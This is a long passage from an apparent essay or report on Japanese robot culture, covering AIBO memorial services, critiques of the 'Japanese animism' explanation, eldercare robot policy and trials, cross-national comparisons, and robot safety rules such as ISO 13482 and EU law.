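The remaining worry is commercial exploitation, which the British principles tried to prevent. Sony discontinued its robot dog AIBO in 2006 and stopped servicing old models, and some of the dogs have since been given funerals. The loss of support showed owners how much they depended on Sony.

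### Funerals for robot dogs

*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes a service at a rural Buddhist temple in spring 2018. About fifty people watched as the priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the spirits of 109 AIBOs on a three-tiered altar. He then walked along the rows waving prayer beads to release the spirits from their mechanical bodies, and read a prayer he had written. Palro, a small humanoid robot, recited the closing sutra.

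After the ceremony, employees of a repair company called A-FUN packed the robots into boxes. A former Sony employee, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, founded A-FUN to look after AIBOs that Sony no longer serviced. The company can get spare parts only from other AIBOs. Its staff call these robots organ donors and refer to repairs as surgery. Norimatsu asked Ōi to hold the services, which began in 2015, to help owners who found it hard to part with a robot beyond repair. At the services White and Katsuno describe, A-FUN's employees outnumber the owners.

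So the ritual has a practical use, because it lets people give up a beloved object for dismantling. It can still be sincere. Human funerals also help the living let go, and families who agree to organ donation may need a ceremony too.

In his prayer, Ōi mentions cybernetics, dynamite and radium, and warns that technology can do good or harm depending on whose hands it is in. He declares that animate and inanimate objects are no different, and that people see a difference only because they observe so poorly. But the Japanese phrase he uses for "the spirit seemingly within the machine" leaves open whether AIBO has one. Ōi told White and Katsuno that his teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have buddha-nature, but he did not understand this until he met AIBO. He says he came to understand it through feeling, not thought.

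By his own account, the robot led him to the animist idea, not the other way round. Another robot owner, a technology consultant called Matsunaga, says he thinks his possessions have spirits "because I want to think so", and that the feeling produces a story that moves him. This sounds more like a choice than an inherited belief.

The AIBO services have precedents. The Japanese have held rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and they also hold them for dolls. But some scholars link the growth of such rites in the late twentieth century to temples' need for new income. Ōi's temple accepts donations for the AIBO services, as is customary, though he and Norimatsu firmly deny that money is the motive.

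### A story with authors

Many critics think Japan's robot culture was largely created by people who stood to gain from it. Šabanović spent four months at a national research institute in 2005 and interviewed 25 researchers at other laboratories. She argues that roboticists assemble traditions to make new machines seem familiar. For example, at that year's World Expo in Aichi, the Robot Pavilion displayed Edo-period mechanical dolls at its entrance as the ancestors of modern robots. The dolls had been largely forgotten until the 1960s, when they resurfaced as evidence against the charge that Japan only developed other countries' inventions.

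Takanori Shibata, who designed the robot seal Paro, tells a similar story about his work. He compares Paro with the woodcarving and handmade paper of his home town, and the robot is made on the site of an old silk mill. The comparison has some basis, since workers trim each seal's fur by hand. But it leaves out Shibata's time as a visiting scholar at MIT and in Zurich while he was developing the robot. His story is also about craftsmanship and does not involve spirits.

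Robertson's criticism is more political. She found that Japanese roboticists who give robots a gender tend to copy stereotypes about men's and women's work without noticing the risk of reinforcing them. When she brought up women's employment, some cut her off by calling it a Western way of thinking. Her book also examines a plan by Shinzo Abe, later Japan's longest-serving prime minister, for robots to provide care and companionship and solve the problems of ageing, low birth rates and labour shortages. According to a review by The Japan Society, she finds similarities between the plan and wartime right-wing propaganda, and calls the result "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism".

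This matters for alignment because the family a robot fits into harmoniously may be one where the women do all the housework. If the robot's makers present this division of labor as Japanese tradition, a Japanese woman who objects to it will seem to be objecting to her own culture.

Robertson sometimes repeats the theory herself. Gygi complains that her articles reuse, almost word for word, a passage describing robots as living things within the Shinto universe. Her political criticism does not depend on that passage, but her use of it shows that even a critic can easily pass on the history that Kureha rejects.

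The more recent *Staging the Robot* supports the critics. It is based on 14 months in robotics laboratories in Japan and Britain in 2022 and 2023, and concludes that the Japanese state, industry, media and universities often overlook the views of the intended users of care robots.

Still, a story that serves the interests of the people who tell it can be true, and even a false one can have real effects. An engineer who grew up in the 1980s hearing that the Japanese see souls in machines might build robots accordingly, even if the tradition was only a few decades old. The cause would then be a modern idea about Japan, which could go out of fashion much faster than a religion could change.

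### Taking talk of heart seriously

White and Katsuno accept the criticism of treating "Japanese animism" as a national essence. But they object that scholars explain robot owners' feelings without taking them seriously. Gray reports that Japanese roboticists have told the pair that "they feel that robots feel". White and Katsuno want to treat such people as thinkers with something to teach, rather than as carriers of an ancient belief or government publicity.

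White and Katsuno's central term is *seimeikan*, a "sense of life". Sony engineers used the word for something they were trying to build, and White and Katsuno also use it for what owners learn to feel. In their view, the ability to sense life in a machine grows with practice and changes with the technology and the market. Owners can enjoy the question of whether a robot is alive without answering it.

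At a meeting of AIBO owners, the anthropologist Akinori Kubo, whose fieldwork Gygi describes, saw one of the robots walk up to a paper screen, look around and push its head through it. An engineer would say that its sensors had failed to recognise the paper as an obstacle, but the robot's owner attributed this to a reckless personality. Other AIBOs responded badly to voices of a certain pitch, so they appeared to dislike particular people. The owners called AIBO an "enigmatic existence", but did not claim that it was literally alive.

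On this evidence, people attribute a personality to a robot largely because it disobeys. Sony had planned for some of this. Its engineers kept Asimov's rule against harming humans but replaced the other two. AIBO was to be attentive and loving towards its owners, and to put up with their sloppy talk while occasionally saying something nasty back. Such behaviour is charming in a toy, but a robot that reminds people to take their medicine should not occasionally ignore them to seem more alive, so its designers may have to choose between reliability and lifelikeness.

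White and Katsuno's approach is good at showing what these relationships are like and how companies learn from them, but less useful for finding out how common the relationships are or what caused them. They admit that the memorial services are a marginal scene, and they chose Ōi because he illustrates their point so well. Because they deliberately stop asking which side of a puzzle is right, their approach also cannot show whether religion played a causal role.

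Taking owners' feelings for robots seriously does not protect owners from exploitation. White and Katsuno warn that companies could use consumers' care for robots against them, for instance by collecting data about their emotions. A Sony executive has said that the essence of the new aibo, released in 2018, is stored on servers that hold its *honzon*, the word for a temple's principal deity. An owner who loves that essence therefore depends on Sony to keep the servers running.

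### What would show that animism changed a design

A roboticist's remark that Japan is an animist country does not show that animism changed a robot. We would need a record, made at the time, showing that designers chose a particular feature over a workable alternative because they or their customers believed the machine had a soul. As with *rinri*, we would also need evidence that designers without such beliefs tended to choose differently when they had similar budgets, parts and customers.

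Visits to shrines fail this test. In December 2005 the company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for the robot's safety and the industry's success. The robot had already been built, and there is no sign that the visit changed it. Kitano, who reports the visit, concedes that legal rules on robot safety will not express an animist point of view.

Sony designed AIBO to seem alive, but there are explanations for this other than animism. Its emotional system used the American psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that basic emotions have universally recognisable expressions. Its engineers considered making it die but decided that this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot. Both choices make sense for any company that wants to sell a lovable toy. The memorial services may have influenced Sony later, since Norimatsu says that they contributed to its decision to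 bring AIBO back. But he is not a neutral witness, and publicity about devoted customers would interest a company whether or not its managers believed that robots have souls.

Šabanović gives a more detailed account of how designers chose the appearance of HRP-2, a humanoid meant for construction sites and homes. They considered modelling it on Mighty Atom, the comic-book robot boy, but chose the style of *Patlabor*, an animated series about working robots, and hired that series' designer. One of HRP-2's engineers explained that Mighty Atom's slim, rounded body left too little room for the parts, that the public already had a fixed image of him, and that people might complain about making a boy work. Culture influenced the decision through cartoons and disapproval of child labour, though the engineer said the main reason was technical.

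Religion shaped Mindar, an android of the Buddhist figure Kannon at the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto. The temple's head monk first wanted to recreate the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers told him this was not yet possible. Mindar instead explains the Heart Sutra and its teaching of emptiness. The monks joke that nothing could teach this better than a robot, which has no attachment to its body. They value Mindar for lacking attachment, not for having a spirit, so it is a poor example of animism. It is also a motorized religious statue, so it provides little evidence about robots built for other purposes.

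The closest case is a group of robots at Waseda University in Tokyo. Researchers there gave the robots a *kokoro* function, named after the Japanese word for heart and mind together. Programmers usually tell a robot how to avoid an obstacle, but the Waseda group wanted the robot to have a reason to avoid it, based on values it had learned from experience. Such a robot might attend to the person who maintains it and ignore a stranger. When a European researcher at a conference told one of the engineers that this was the wrong way to think about minds, the engineer attributed the disagreement to culture. He told Šabanović that Japan has "a strong animism idea", so people there can imagine a mind in artificial things as well as in stones and trees.

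Here an engineer connects animism with a specific function. But he was defending the design afterwards, in English, to Šabanović, a foreign researcher who he knew was comparing countries. He was probably not just tailoring his answer to her, since she found similar concerns with culture in roboticists' publications. A stronger objection is that Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot whose emotional drives govern its behaviour, in the United States at about the same time without relying on Shinto. Šabanović notes that the Japanese engineers tend to leave such robots out of their account.

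Animism may have made the Waseda engineers more comfortable with their project, or given them a good way to explain it, but there is no evidence that they would have built a different robot without it. None of the documented cases shows that animism changed a robot's design. A laboratory notebook in which someone rejected a cheaper design because it would offend the robot's spirit would show this, but the anthropologists who have spent months in these laboratories have not reported one so far.

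## How eldercare priorities shaped robots in Japan and elsewhere

It is easier to test whether eldercare policy changed robots than whether animism did, because Japanese ministries publish what they want a care robot to do, how much they will pay towards it and what a care home gains by installing one. We can compare these documents with the robots that companies built and how care workers used them.

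### The shortage behind the policy

Just under 30 percent of people in Japan are 65 or older. The economy ministry expects the share to approach 35 percent by 2040, and the working-age population has been shrinking since 1995. According to a health ministry briefing of June 2026, Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and needs about 2.4 million in fiscal 2026. In 2040 it will need 2.72 million, or 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The prefectures based these estimates on the services that municipalities plan to provide, so the numbers would change if families provided more or less care.

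The health ministry's January 2026 briefing lists technology as one of several remedies, alongside higher pay, wider recruitment, a better public image for care work and more workers from abroad.

### From a list of tasks to a machine

In November 2012, Japan's health ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a list of care tasks for which they wanted robots. They have revised it three times, most recently in METI's *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024), which took effect in April 2025.

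| Version | Areas | Items | Examples of what was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 | 5 | Lifting aids, powered walkers, monitoring in care homes |
| 2014 | 5 | 8 | Bathing aids, indoor walking aids |
| 2017 | 6 | 13 | Communication robots, toileting prediction |
| 2024 | 9 | 16 | Exercise, nutrition and dementia support |

According to the 2014 version, the ministries chose tasks that mattered to care workers and older people, had many potential users and made sense for a robot. The robot also had to make older people more independent and lighten the carers' work. The 2017 revision followed a large trial of communication robots. In 2024 the ministries replaced "robot" with "technology" in the list's title, saying in their explanation that the needs of care homes should come before the technology.

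Each item has a specification that turns the priority into design requirements. An earlier specification for lifting machines defines them as devices that add power when a carer lifts someone between a bed and a wheelchair. The current one starts with the older person, for whom the transfer must be safe, reassuring and free of strain, and it also covers toilet transfers. Both require a machine that one carer can operate from start to finish and that needs no building work. Both exclude suspended lifts, which hold a person in a sling.

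A company therefore can't qualify with a ceiling hoist or a machine that needs two operators. The new wording also changed the alignment target. Technically, a machine could meet the earlier definition by sparing the carer's back, even if the person it lifted was terrified.

METI also pays companies to develop the machines. According to its 2016 plan, firms had held back because they could not see a market, the devices needed special care in development, and users' opinions rarely reached the engineers. The ministry responded with subsidies and staged reviews meant to make devices cheaper and easier to use. A more recent METI programme covers a third of the cost for large companies and two thirds for small ones.

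According to the January 2026 briefing, public money covers four fifths of the price when care homes buy eligible equipment. For a device that costs 1,000,000 yen, the home pays 200,000, the prefecture 160,000 and the national government 640,000. An official catalogue lists products that qualify, though prefectures can approve others. The ministry now concentrates this support on monitoring devices, record-keeping software and headsets for staff, because trials have confirmed that these save time.

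Japan's long-term care insurance also pays a monthly bonus of roughly 100 yen per resident to homes that use at least one technology, such as a monitoring sensor, and report the results. The bonus rises to roughly 1,000 yen for homes that use several technologies and can show an improvement.

The other incentive is permission to employ fewer people. Fee-paying homes with care normally need one full-time carer or nurse for every three residents who need care. Since 2024, a home that uses several technologies can apply to lower this to 0.9 for every three, so a home with 60 residents who need care would need 18 staff instead of 20. It must first try the new arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing levels and submit data showing that the quality of care has not fallen and the burden on staff has eased. But the average home of this type already employs one worker for every 2.6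 residents, or about 23 for 60, so the concession matters mainly to homes close to the minimum.

The government's published outcome targets cover overtime, paid leave, staff turnover and staffing levels, all of which concern workers. A device could count as a success under these targets without making any resident happier, although homes that want the lower staffing minimum must show that care has not suffered.

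### What care homes installed

These incentives favour sensors, and the Japan Research Institute (2025) reports that monitoring devices were the most widespread type, though only 30 percent of residential providers had them. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) gives a much higher figure for sensors, with 66.7 percent of residential homes using a bed sensor every day and 9.1 percent using a transfer aid, even though transfer aids attract larger subsidies.

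The two figures for sensors do not prove that use has doubled. The lower one comes from a survey several years old, and the surveys may have defined monitoring differently. In autumn 2025 the health ministry sent a questionnaire to 19,606 providers and received 6,875 replies, but it deliberately included extra homes that claim technology bonuses. Unless analysts correct for this, the devices will seem more common than they are. The gap between sensors and lifting machines is too large for these problems to explain.

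The January 2026 briefing also reports how much time the devices save. Sensors cut the time each night worker spends on direct care and patrols by 17 minutes. Devices that predict when someone needs the toilet save about 3 minutes per worker per shift, and better record-keeping saves about 6. A lifting aid that lets one carer do the work of two saves 9 minutes per toilet trip.

These savings are small compared with the shortage. Seventeen minutes is 3.5 percent of an eight-hour shift, and even if a worker saved the 17, 6 and 3 minutes in the same shift, the total would be only 5.4 percent. The 570,000 additional workers are 21 percent of the workforce that Japan will need in 2040.

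### Hug, Paro and Pepper in a care home

The anthropologist James Wright did more than 18 months of fieldwork in Japan from 2016 onwards, including time at a care home that was trying out three robots. He describes the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

Hug, made by the Fuji Corporation, is a lifting machine on wheels. A seated person leans forward onto its padded arms, and it raises them and carries them to a bed, wheelchair or toilet. It closely fits the ministries' specification, since one carer can run it and it needs no installation. Staff stopped using it after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it could lift only a few residents comfortably.

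Robear, a more famous lifting robot, never went on sale or entered routine use in care homes. The research institute RIKEN presented the 140-kilogram machine in 2015. It had the face of a bear cub and could lift a person from a bed in its arms. Photographs of it still illustrate articles about Japanese care robots, which misleads foreign readers about what Japanese care homes contain.

The designer of Paro, a robot seal, wanted the benefits of animal therapy without bites, allergies or the work of looking after an animal. He chose a seal because few people have lived with one, so they would not compare it with the real animal as they would a robot cat. The care home also hoped that Paro would occupy residents with dementia who kept making the same demands of staff.

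Staff and residents liked Paro more than Hug, but Paro needed supervision. One resident kept trying to pull off its fur. Another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Wright did not find that Paro reduced the repetitive behaviour of people with severe dementia.

In an Australian trial, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 care facilities, with 415 residents who had dementia, to the robotic seal Paro, to the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, or to usual care. Residents in the first two groups had 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks. Paro did better than usual care on some measures of mood and agitation, but its only clear advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort may therefore come from having something soft to hold.

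Pepper, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall, was supposed to lead the afternoon exercises so that staff could do other work. Care workers had to start it up, wheel it to the front and then stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions, because otherwise the residents did not join in. It had few songs and routines, and after some weeks people were bored. SoftBank had launched Pepper in 2014 as a general-purpose robot, not one designed for care homes, and a French company, Aldebaran, did much of the engineering. Other care projects have since used it, including CARESSES, a trial of robots adapted to their users' cultures.

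Wright concludes that the robots failed to save labour because staff had to look after them, which meant moving, cleaning, charging, explaining and watching them. This is strong evidence about how the robots fitted into the working day, which a questionnaire would probably miss. But it comes mainly from one home and three conspicuous robots, while the most common devices in Japanese care are sensors.

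The three robots also show that the priority list had limited influence. Paro went on sale in 2005, seven years before the list existed, and the list did not include communication robots until 2017. Robear's predecessor dates from 2009. Of the machines described here, only Hug looks like a product of the list, and it was the first one the staff gave up on.

### Whether robots replace care workers

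Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) studied a much larger group of homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*. They used data on 860 Japanese nursing homes from 2017. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots would be misleading, because well-run homes may be better both at buying equipment and at keeping staff. The researchers therefore used the fact that some prefectures subsidised robots more generously than others. In its simplest form, their method divides one difference by another:

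effect of robots = difference in staffing between generous and less generous prefectures / difference in the share of homes with robots

Suppose, with invented numbers, that generous subsidies raise the share of homes with robots by 20 percentage points and average staffing by one worker per home. The estimated effect of adopting robots is then 1 / 0.2 = 5 workers per home.

Eggleston and her colleagues found that robots increased employment. Homes that adopted them had more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and less trouble keeping staff. The monthly wages of regular nurses fell, possibly because they had fewer burdensome shifts. In a later study that followed homes over time, the same researchers linked robots, especially monitoring devices, to more staff, less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores.

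The method works only if the subsidies affect staffing through robots alone. If prefectures with generous robot subsidies also did more to recruit carers, the estimated effect of robots would include the effect of that recruitment. Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with the fear that care homes buy robots to dismiss staff.

They also don't contradict Wright. A sensor that spares a night worker some of her rounds can make the job more bearable, while a humanoid that needs an assistant makes it harder. Japanese policy calls both of them robots, so whether robots help in eldercare is too broad a question to have a single answer.

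### The same robot in other countries

If Japanese culture explained the appeal of Japanese care robots, they should appeal less to people elsewhere. Paro is a good test because it has sold in many countries with little change to its design.

Paro, a robot seal, did well in Denmark, where the Danish Technological Institute distributed it and trained care workers to use it. Most Danish municipalities had reportedly bought it by the early 2010s. In an experiment by Karen Thodberg and colleagues (2016), 100 Danish nursing-home residents had regular visits for six weeks from a person who brought a dog, a Paro or a toy cat. Residents touched, looked at and talked to the dog and the Paro more than the toy cat. Denmark has no Shinto tradition, so people can enjoy Paro without one.

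Paro's status varied by country. Many of its early Japanese buyers were private individuals who wanted something like a pet, while Danish buyers were mostly public institutions that treated it as a tool for trained staff. In the United States, it has been a regulated medical device since 2009. Culture may have contributed to these differences, but so did sellers, regulators and budgets.

Silbot, a South Korean robot that leads brain-training games for older people, was taken to Denmark and Finland. In *Studying Robots Outside the Lab*, Lasse Blond (2019) reports a two-year ethnographic study of its introduction in Danish eldercare. He found that the designers could not control how people used it, and that staff and users largely decided what kind of social being it was. This supports the idea that local context shapes a robot, but that context includes the staff, the building and the purpose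 of the programme as well as the nation. Finland is a useful comparison because it resembles Denmark in wealth and welfare. If Silbot fared differently in the two countries, a contrast between East and West could not explain why.

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 152 healthcare workers in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile what they thought of four kinds of robot. Each worker watched videos of a robot that delivers supplies, one that lifts patients into bed (Robear), one that measures vital signs and one that helps people walk.

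Both groups liked all four robots. On a seven-point scale, the lifting robot had the lowest overall rating in the United States (5.46, against 5.84 for the delivery robot), while in Mexico and Chile it scored about the same as the robot that measures vital signs (6.10 and 6.09). Across the whole sample, people expected the lifting robot to be less useful than the delivery robot and judged it slightly less ethical.

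Londoño and colleagues describe the differences between countries as small, which is fair for most measures but not quite for people's intention to use the robots. For the delivery robot, the Americans averaged 4.85 and the Latin Americans 3.67, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, even though the Latin Americans had more positive attitudes. The questions asked whether people would use the robot within the next one or two years, so the obvious explanation is that fewer Latin Americans expected their employer to be able to afford one.

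Money also affected how participants understood fairness. Mexicans and Chileans mostly worried about who could afford robots, while Americans worried about biased algorithms. On privacy, Americans cited their country's health-privacy law. These answers show that institutions influence what people ask of a robot, even when their basic concerns are the same. The study had no Japanese participants, and none of the participants had to work with the robots.

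### Culture against its rivals

An ageing population gives a country a reason to want care robots, whatever its religion. China had 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23 percent of its population, and People's Daily reports that robots are entering eldercare there too. But ageing does not determine how a country responds. Italy also has a very old population, but many Italian families employ migrant carers at home, and the government has not made care robots a comparable national priority.

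A rival explanation is that Japan builds robots because it does not want foreign workers. This fits the start of the policy. When the ministries wrote their list in 2012, Japan admitted few foreign carers, mainly under trade agreements with Indonesia and the Philippines. It fits later years less well, because Japan kept spending on care technology as it opened more routes for foreign carers. It opened its technical trainee programme to care work in 2017, and in 2019 it created a new visa for workers in care and other short-staffed sectors. More recently, Daily Pakistan reported plans to let newly opened care homes hire foreign trainees if their parent organisation was at least three years old.

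Restrictions on immigration probably made robots more attractive to politicians at first, but the health ministry now promotes both robots and migrant labour. Wright suggests that the two may even complement each other. If robots standardise care work, care homes can more easily give it to people with little training and limited Japanese, including migrants. Robots would then change who does the work and what they are paid, without replacing human workers.

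The influence of industrial policy is clearest in the documents. The 2014 list refers to the national growth strategy of 2013, which included a five-year plan for care robots. METI's 2016 plan was meant to create a new market, and the target for its more recent programme is to have 5 percent of the devices it has helped to test on sale abroad by 2035. The aim of creating a market may also explain why the specifications exclude suspended lifts. These lifts already existed and worked, so subsidising them would have helped carers' backs without creating a new industry. But the ministries do not give this as their reason, and they may simply have thought that the lifts needed no further development.

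The latest national target is much larger. On 30 June 2026, METI revised its robotics strategy to aim for 10 million AI robots in 18 fields by 2040 (IT之家, *日本目标到2040年部署1000万台AI机器人，应对劳动力短缺*, 2026). The ministry will give 1 trillion yen over five years to Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, NEC, Honda, Sony and others, to develop the AI model for the robots. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) puts the investment at about 6 billion US dollars. The fields include nursing, manufacturing and the food industry (Udinmwen, *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce*, 2026), so eldercare is part of the case for the plan but not its main purpose.

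The target is also very ambitious. *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports a draft government plan with an interim goal of 350,000. Reaching 10 million ten years later would require the number of robots to grow by about 40 percent a year. The experience with Hug also suggests that deployed robots can go unused.

The trials of 2026 are more modest. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid called D1 carrying dishes on a tray at Juko Osu Hospital in Nagoya. At a care-equipment fair in Tokyo in October, the Korean journalist Seo Hye-jin (2026) watched a robot called Ena fold a T-shirt and put it in a bag. An employee was controlling it remotely, and the company is still developing it. A company representative said the aim was to give robots the jobs that care workers do not have to do themselves.

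These robots fetch and tidy, while humans do the work that involves touching people. This fits the survey of healthcare workers, in which Americans rated the delivery robot higher than the lifting robot. It also means that the new humanoids, despite their human shape, have a role closer to that of an appliance than a companion.

Culture still has some influence. Gray argues that Japan had long imagined robots as friendly partners and that the ageing population turned this vision into a practical concern. Popular images of robots may well have helped ministers win support for the policy and companies attract investors. Culture can also lead to fewer robots. In an earlier article on Hug, Wright emphasises how much the care workers valued touch when they moved residents. The habit of lifting by hand is at least as much a part of Japanese care culture as a fondness for Mighty Atom.

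The available evidence suggests that ageing populations created the demand for care robots, and that industrial policy largely determined which machines companies developed. Which ones stayed in use then depended on insurance rules and care workers' daily routines. National values appear to have mattered less, since Japan's care homes have mostly installed sensors under mattresses even though the country is supposedly the fondest of robot companions.

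### Dignity, deception and human contact

Critics of care robots object that older people will lose human company. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that robots cannot meet people's emotional needs and that homes under financial pressure would use them to cut staff. For some residents, the person who washes or feeds them may be the only person they talk to all day.

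Defenders reply that a robot can take over the chores and leave carers more time for conversation. The health ministry officially promises the same. A paper of August 2026 defines higher productivity in care as a lighter load for staff and more time for direct care. Later work by Eggleston and her colleagues gives this promise some support. They found that care workers in homes with robots shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch.

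However, the 17 minutes that sensors save each night worker, according to the ministry, come from patrols and direct care combined, so part of the saving may be contact that residents no longer get. Residents who are asleep may prefer not to be disturbed, but someone lying awake and frightened might have been glad of the visit. Managers decide whether residents get that time back during the day, and the rule that lets some homes employ fewer people gives managers a reason to use it differently.

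People also disagree about how care robots affect dignity. Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the Robots*, warn that lifting and moving people by machine could make them feel like objects. One of the healthcare workers in Londoño and colleagues' survey feared the same. Others pointed out that machines prevent injuries to patients and nurses, and that walking again with a robot's help gives people back some dignity. Some people would also rather have a machine than a stranger help them in the toilet. It matters who controls the machine. Being moved by a lift is better than being moved by two tired carers who don't ask first if the person can stop the lift with a button, but worse if they can't.

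Robert Sparrow's objection about deception applies mainly to companions such as Paro. Paro's defenders answer that a calmer resident may need fewer sedatives. The Australian trial weakens both positions. If a switched-off Paro comforts people nearly as well, the comfort does not depend much on deceiving them, but it also does not justify the price of a robot. The electronics clearly add engagement, which is valuable for a withdrawn resident but risky for one who will no longer go to dinner without her Paro.

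## How countries define a safe robot in law and technical standards

Officials use the word "safe" to mean protection against several kinds of danger. In the oldest and narrowest sense, a robot is safe if it is unlikely to injure people. Many rules now also require it not to manipulate people or leak what it learns about them. A care robot that never bruises anyone could still frighten a lonely woman into buying an upgrade, or send pictures of her home to a foreign government. Some governments also require that robots not threaten social order or national security.

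A country can be strict about one of these dangers and relaxed about the others, so countries cannot be ranked simply from most to least cautious.

| Place | What its robot rules stress | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Injury | Guidelines, test zones, voluntary standards |
| European Union | Injury, manipulation and privacy | Binding law backed by standards |
| South Korea | Injury, openness about the use of AI | Promotion laws with some binding duties |
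| China | Social order, emotional dependence | Industrial plans, rules for online services |
| United States | National security | Sector rules, import restrictions |

### Japan's guidelines and test zones

Japan's safety guidelines for household and care robots began as part of a plan to sell the robots. In May 2006 the Robot Policy Study Group, a panel of experts, urged the government to do more to bring robots to market and asked for accompanying safety guidelines. The panel assumed that introducing a robot brings some benefit. It said designers should then remove as much risk as they can and add protective devices for the rest. It also wanted further study of who would be liable under Japan's Product Liability Act if a robot caused an accident.

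METI's 2007 draft guidelines defined risk as how often a danger occurs combined with how serious it is, according to *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots* (2007). European machinery law defines risk in almost the same way, as the probability of an injury combined with its degree. Both definitions follow ordinary engineering practice, so this part of the guidelines is not particularly Japanese.

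A better candidate for a Japanese standard is the phrase *anzen anshin*, "safety and peace of mind", which appears in the title of METI's 2010 slides on living with robots. *Anshin* is a feeling, so a harmless robot could still fail to provide it. But Japanese officials use the same phrase about food and policing, and EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce the psychological stress that machines cause. The body of the slides is more technical and sorts robots by how much they touch people, decide for themselves and deal with strangers. A robot suit touches its wearer constantly but decides little, while a general-purpose humanoid decides a lot and may meet anyone.

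Japan also created places where engineers could test robots before general rules existed. In 2003 the government approved the first special zone for robots, in Fukuoka Prefecture, where Waseda University tested two-legged robots. The zone came from a general deregulation programme, which also created zones where farmers could brew and sell unrefined sake, so it is weak evidence that Japan was especially open to robots. Since April 2023, a national law has let small remote-controlled robots use pavements at up to 6 km/h, the existing speed limit for electric wheelchairs, after their operators notify the authorities.

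Industrial policy is easy to find in the documents. In 2008 the government set up another study group, on the robot industry. According to slides from the Cabinet Office of Japan, its panel of researchers, manufacturers and service companies was to discuss safety rules alongside business models and ways to counter competitors in Europe and Asia that were catching up quickly.

For years, Japanese workplace rules generally kept industrial robots with motors above 80 watts behind fences or similar barriers. This strictness is hard to explain if affection for robots made Japan's rules lenient. The labour ministry later relaxed the requirement. According to slides from Japan's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health, an employer can now let people work beside such a robot if a risk assessment finds no danger or the robot meets the international standard for industrial robots. The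 change moved Japan towards an international rule that was more permissive than its own.

Japan's AI promotion law, passed in May 2025, continues the preference for soft law. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. In July 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots. A working group on robotics wrote the guide, which does not create legal duties.

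### How ISO 13482 reduces risk

The most influential text on the physical safety of care robots is an international standard, ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for personal care robots. Japan contributed a great deal to it. NEDO, a Japanese public agency that funds technology, ran a project to make life-support robots practical, and a new centre in Tsukuba tested robots for the project. A NEDO committee (2014) later evaluated the project. Japanese products, including a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair, were the first to receive certificates. But an engineer based in Europe led the international working group, and members from many countries had to agree on the text.

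The standard relies on a general procedure for machines. Suppose a robot uses its arm to help a frail woman stand up from her bed.

1. The manufacturer sets the limits of use. It describes who will use the robot, where, and how they might predictably misuse it, for example by hanging a heavy coat on the arm.
2. It lists the hazards. The arm might trap her fingers against the bed rail.
3. It estimates each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability. The probability depends on how often her hand is near the rail, how often the arm moves wrongly and whether she could pull away in time.
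4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If not, it reduces the risk and goes through the steps again, because a remedy can create a new hazard. A weaker motor is gentler on her fingers but might drop her.

The manufacturer must also address hazards in a set order. It must first try to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by leaving a wider gap between arm and rail. If that isn't enough, it adds protection, such as a sensor that stops the arm. Warnings in the manual come last, so a company can't make a dangerous arm acceptable just by telling users to keep their fingers clear.

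The more a sensor matters, the more reliable it has to be. Engineers grade safety functions from *a* to *e*. At level *d*, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. For a robot that is switched on all year, this allows a yearly probability of up to about

8,760 hours × 0.000001 per hour ≈ 0.009

or just under 1 percent. Among 10,000 such robots, up to about 88 might lose the protective function in a year. Most of these failures would injure nobody, since a hand also has to be in the way at the time.

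Societies might differ over whether 88 failures are too many, but a shared standard leaves little room for disagreement because an international committee has already set the required reliability. Age may matter more than nationality here. ISO's draft new edition of *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) warns manufacturers to check whether some of the standard figures for safe distances suit older people and children.

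Besides collisions, the draft covers mental stress, robots' autonomous decisions and whether people notice a robot coming. It also adds cybersecurity and data privacy. Its scope is still mainly human safety, and it excludes toys, medical devices and military robots. It has no separate chapter on flattery or on robots that make their owners dependent. In June 2026 ISO still listed the revision as a final draft, though the testing company Intertek already advertises training on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

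### The European Union's two laws

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a risk assessment and sets out nearly the same five steps. It goes further than most older machine rules on how robots interact with people. Manufacturers must minimise the operator's psychological stress. A machine that learns must, where relevant, respond to people appropriately through words, gestures or facial expressions, and tell operators clearly what it is going to do and why. It must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

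These requirements resemble the courtesy and readability that writers often present as Japanese concerns. They come from a law that the EU passed under its power over the internal market, and the law's first stated purposes include removing obstacles to trade. An official could have wanted them without ever thinking about robots' place in society, because workers are more likely to get hurt by a machine they can't predict.

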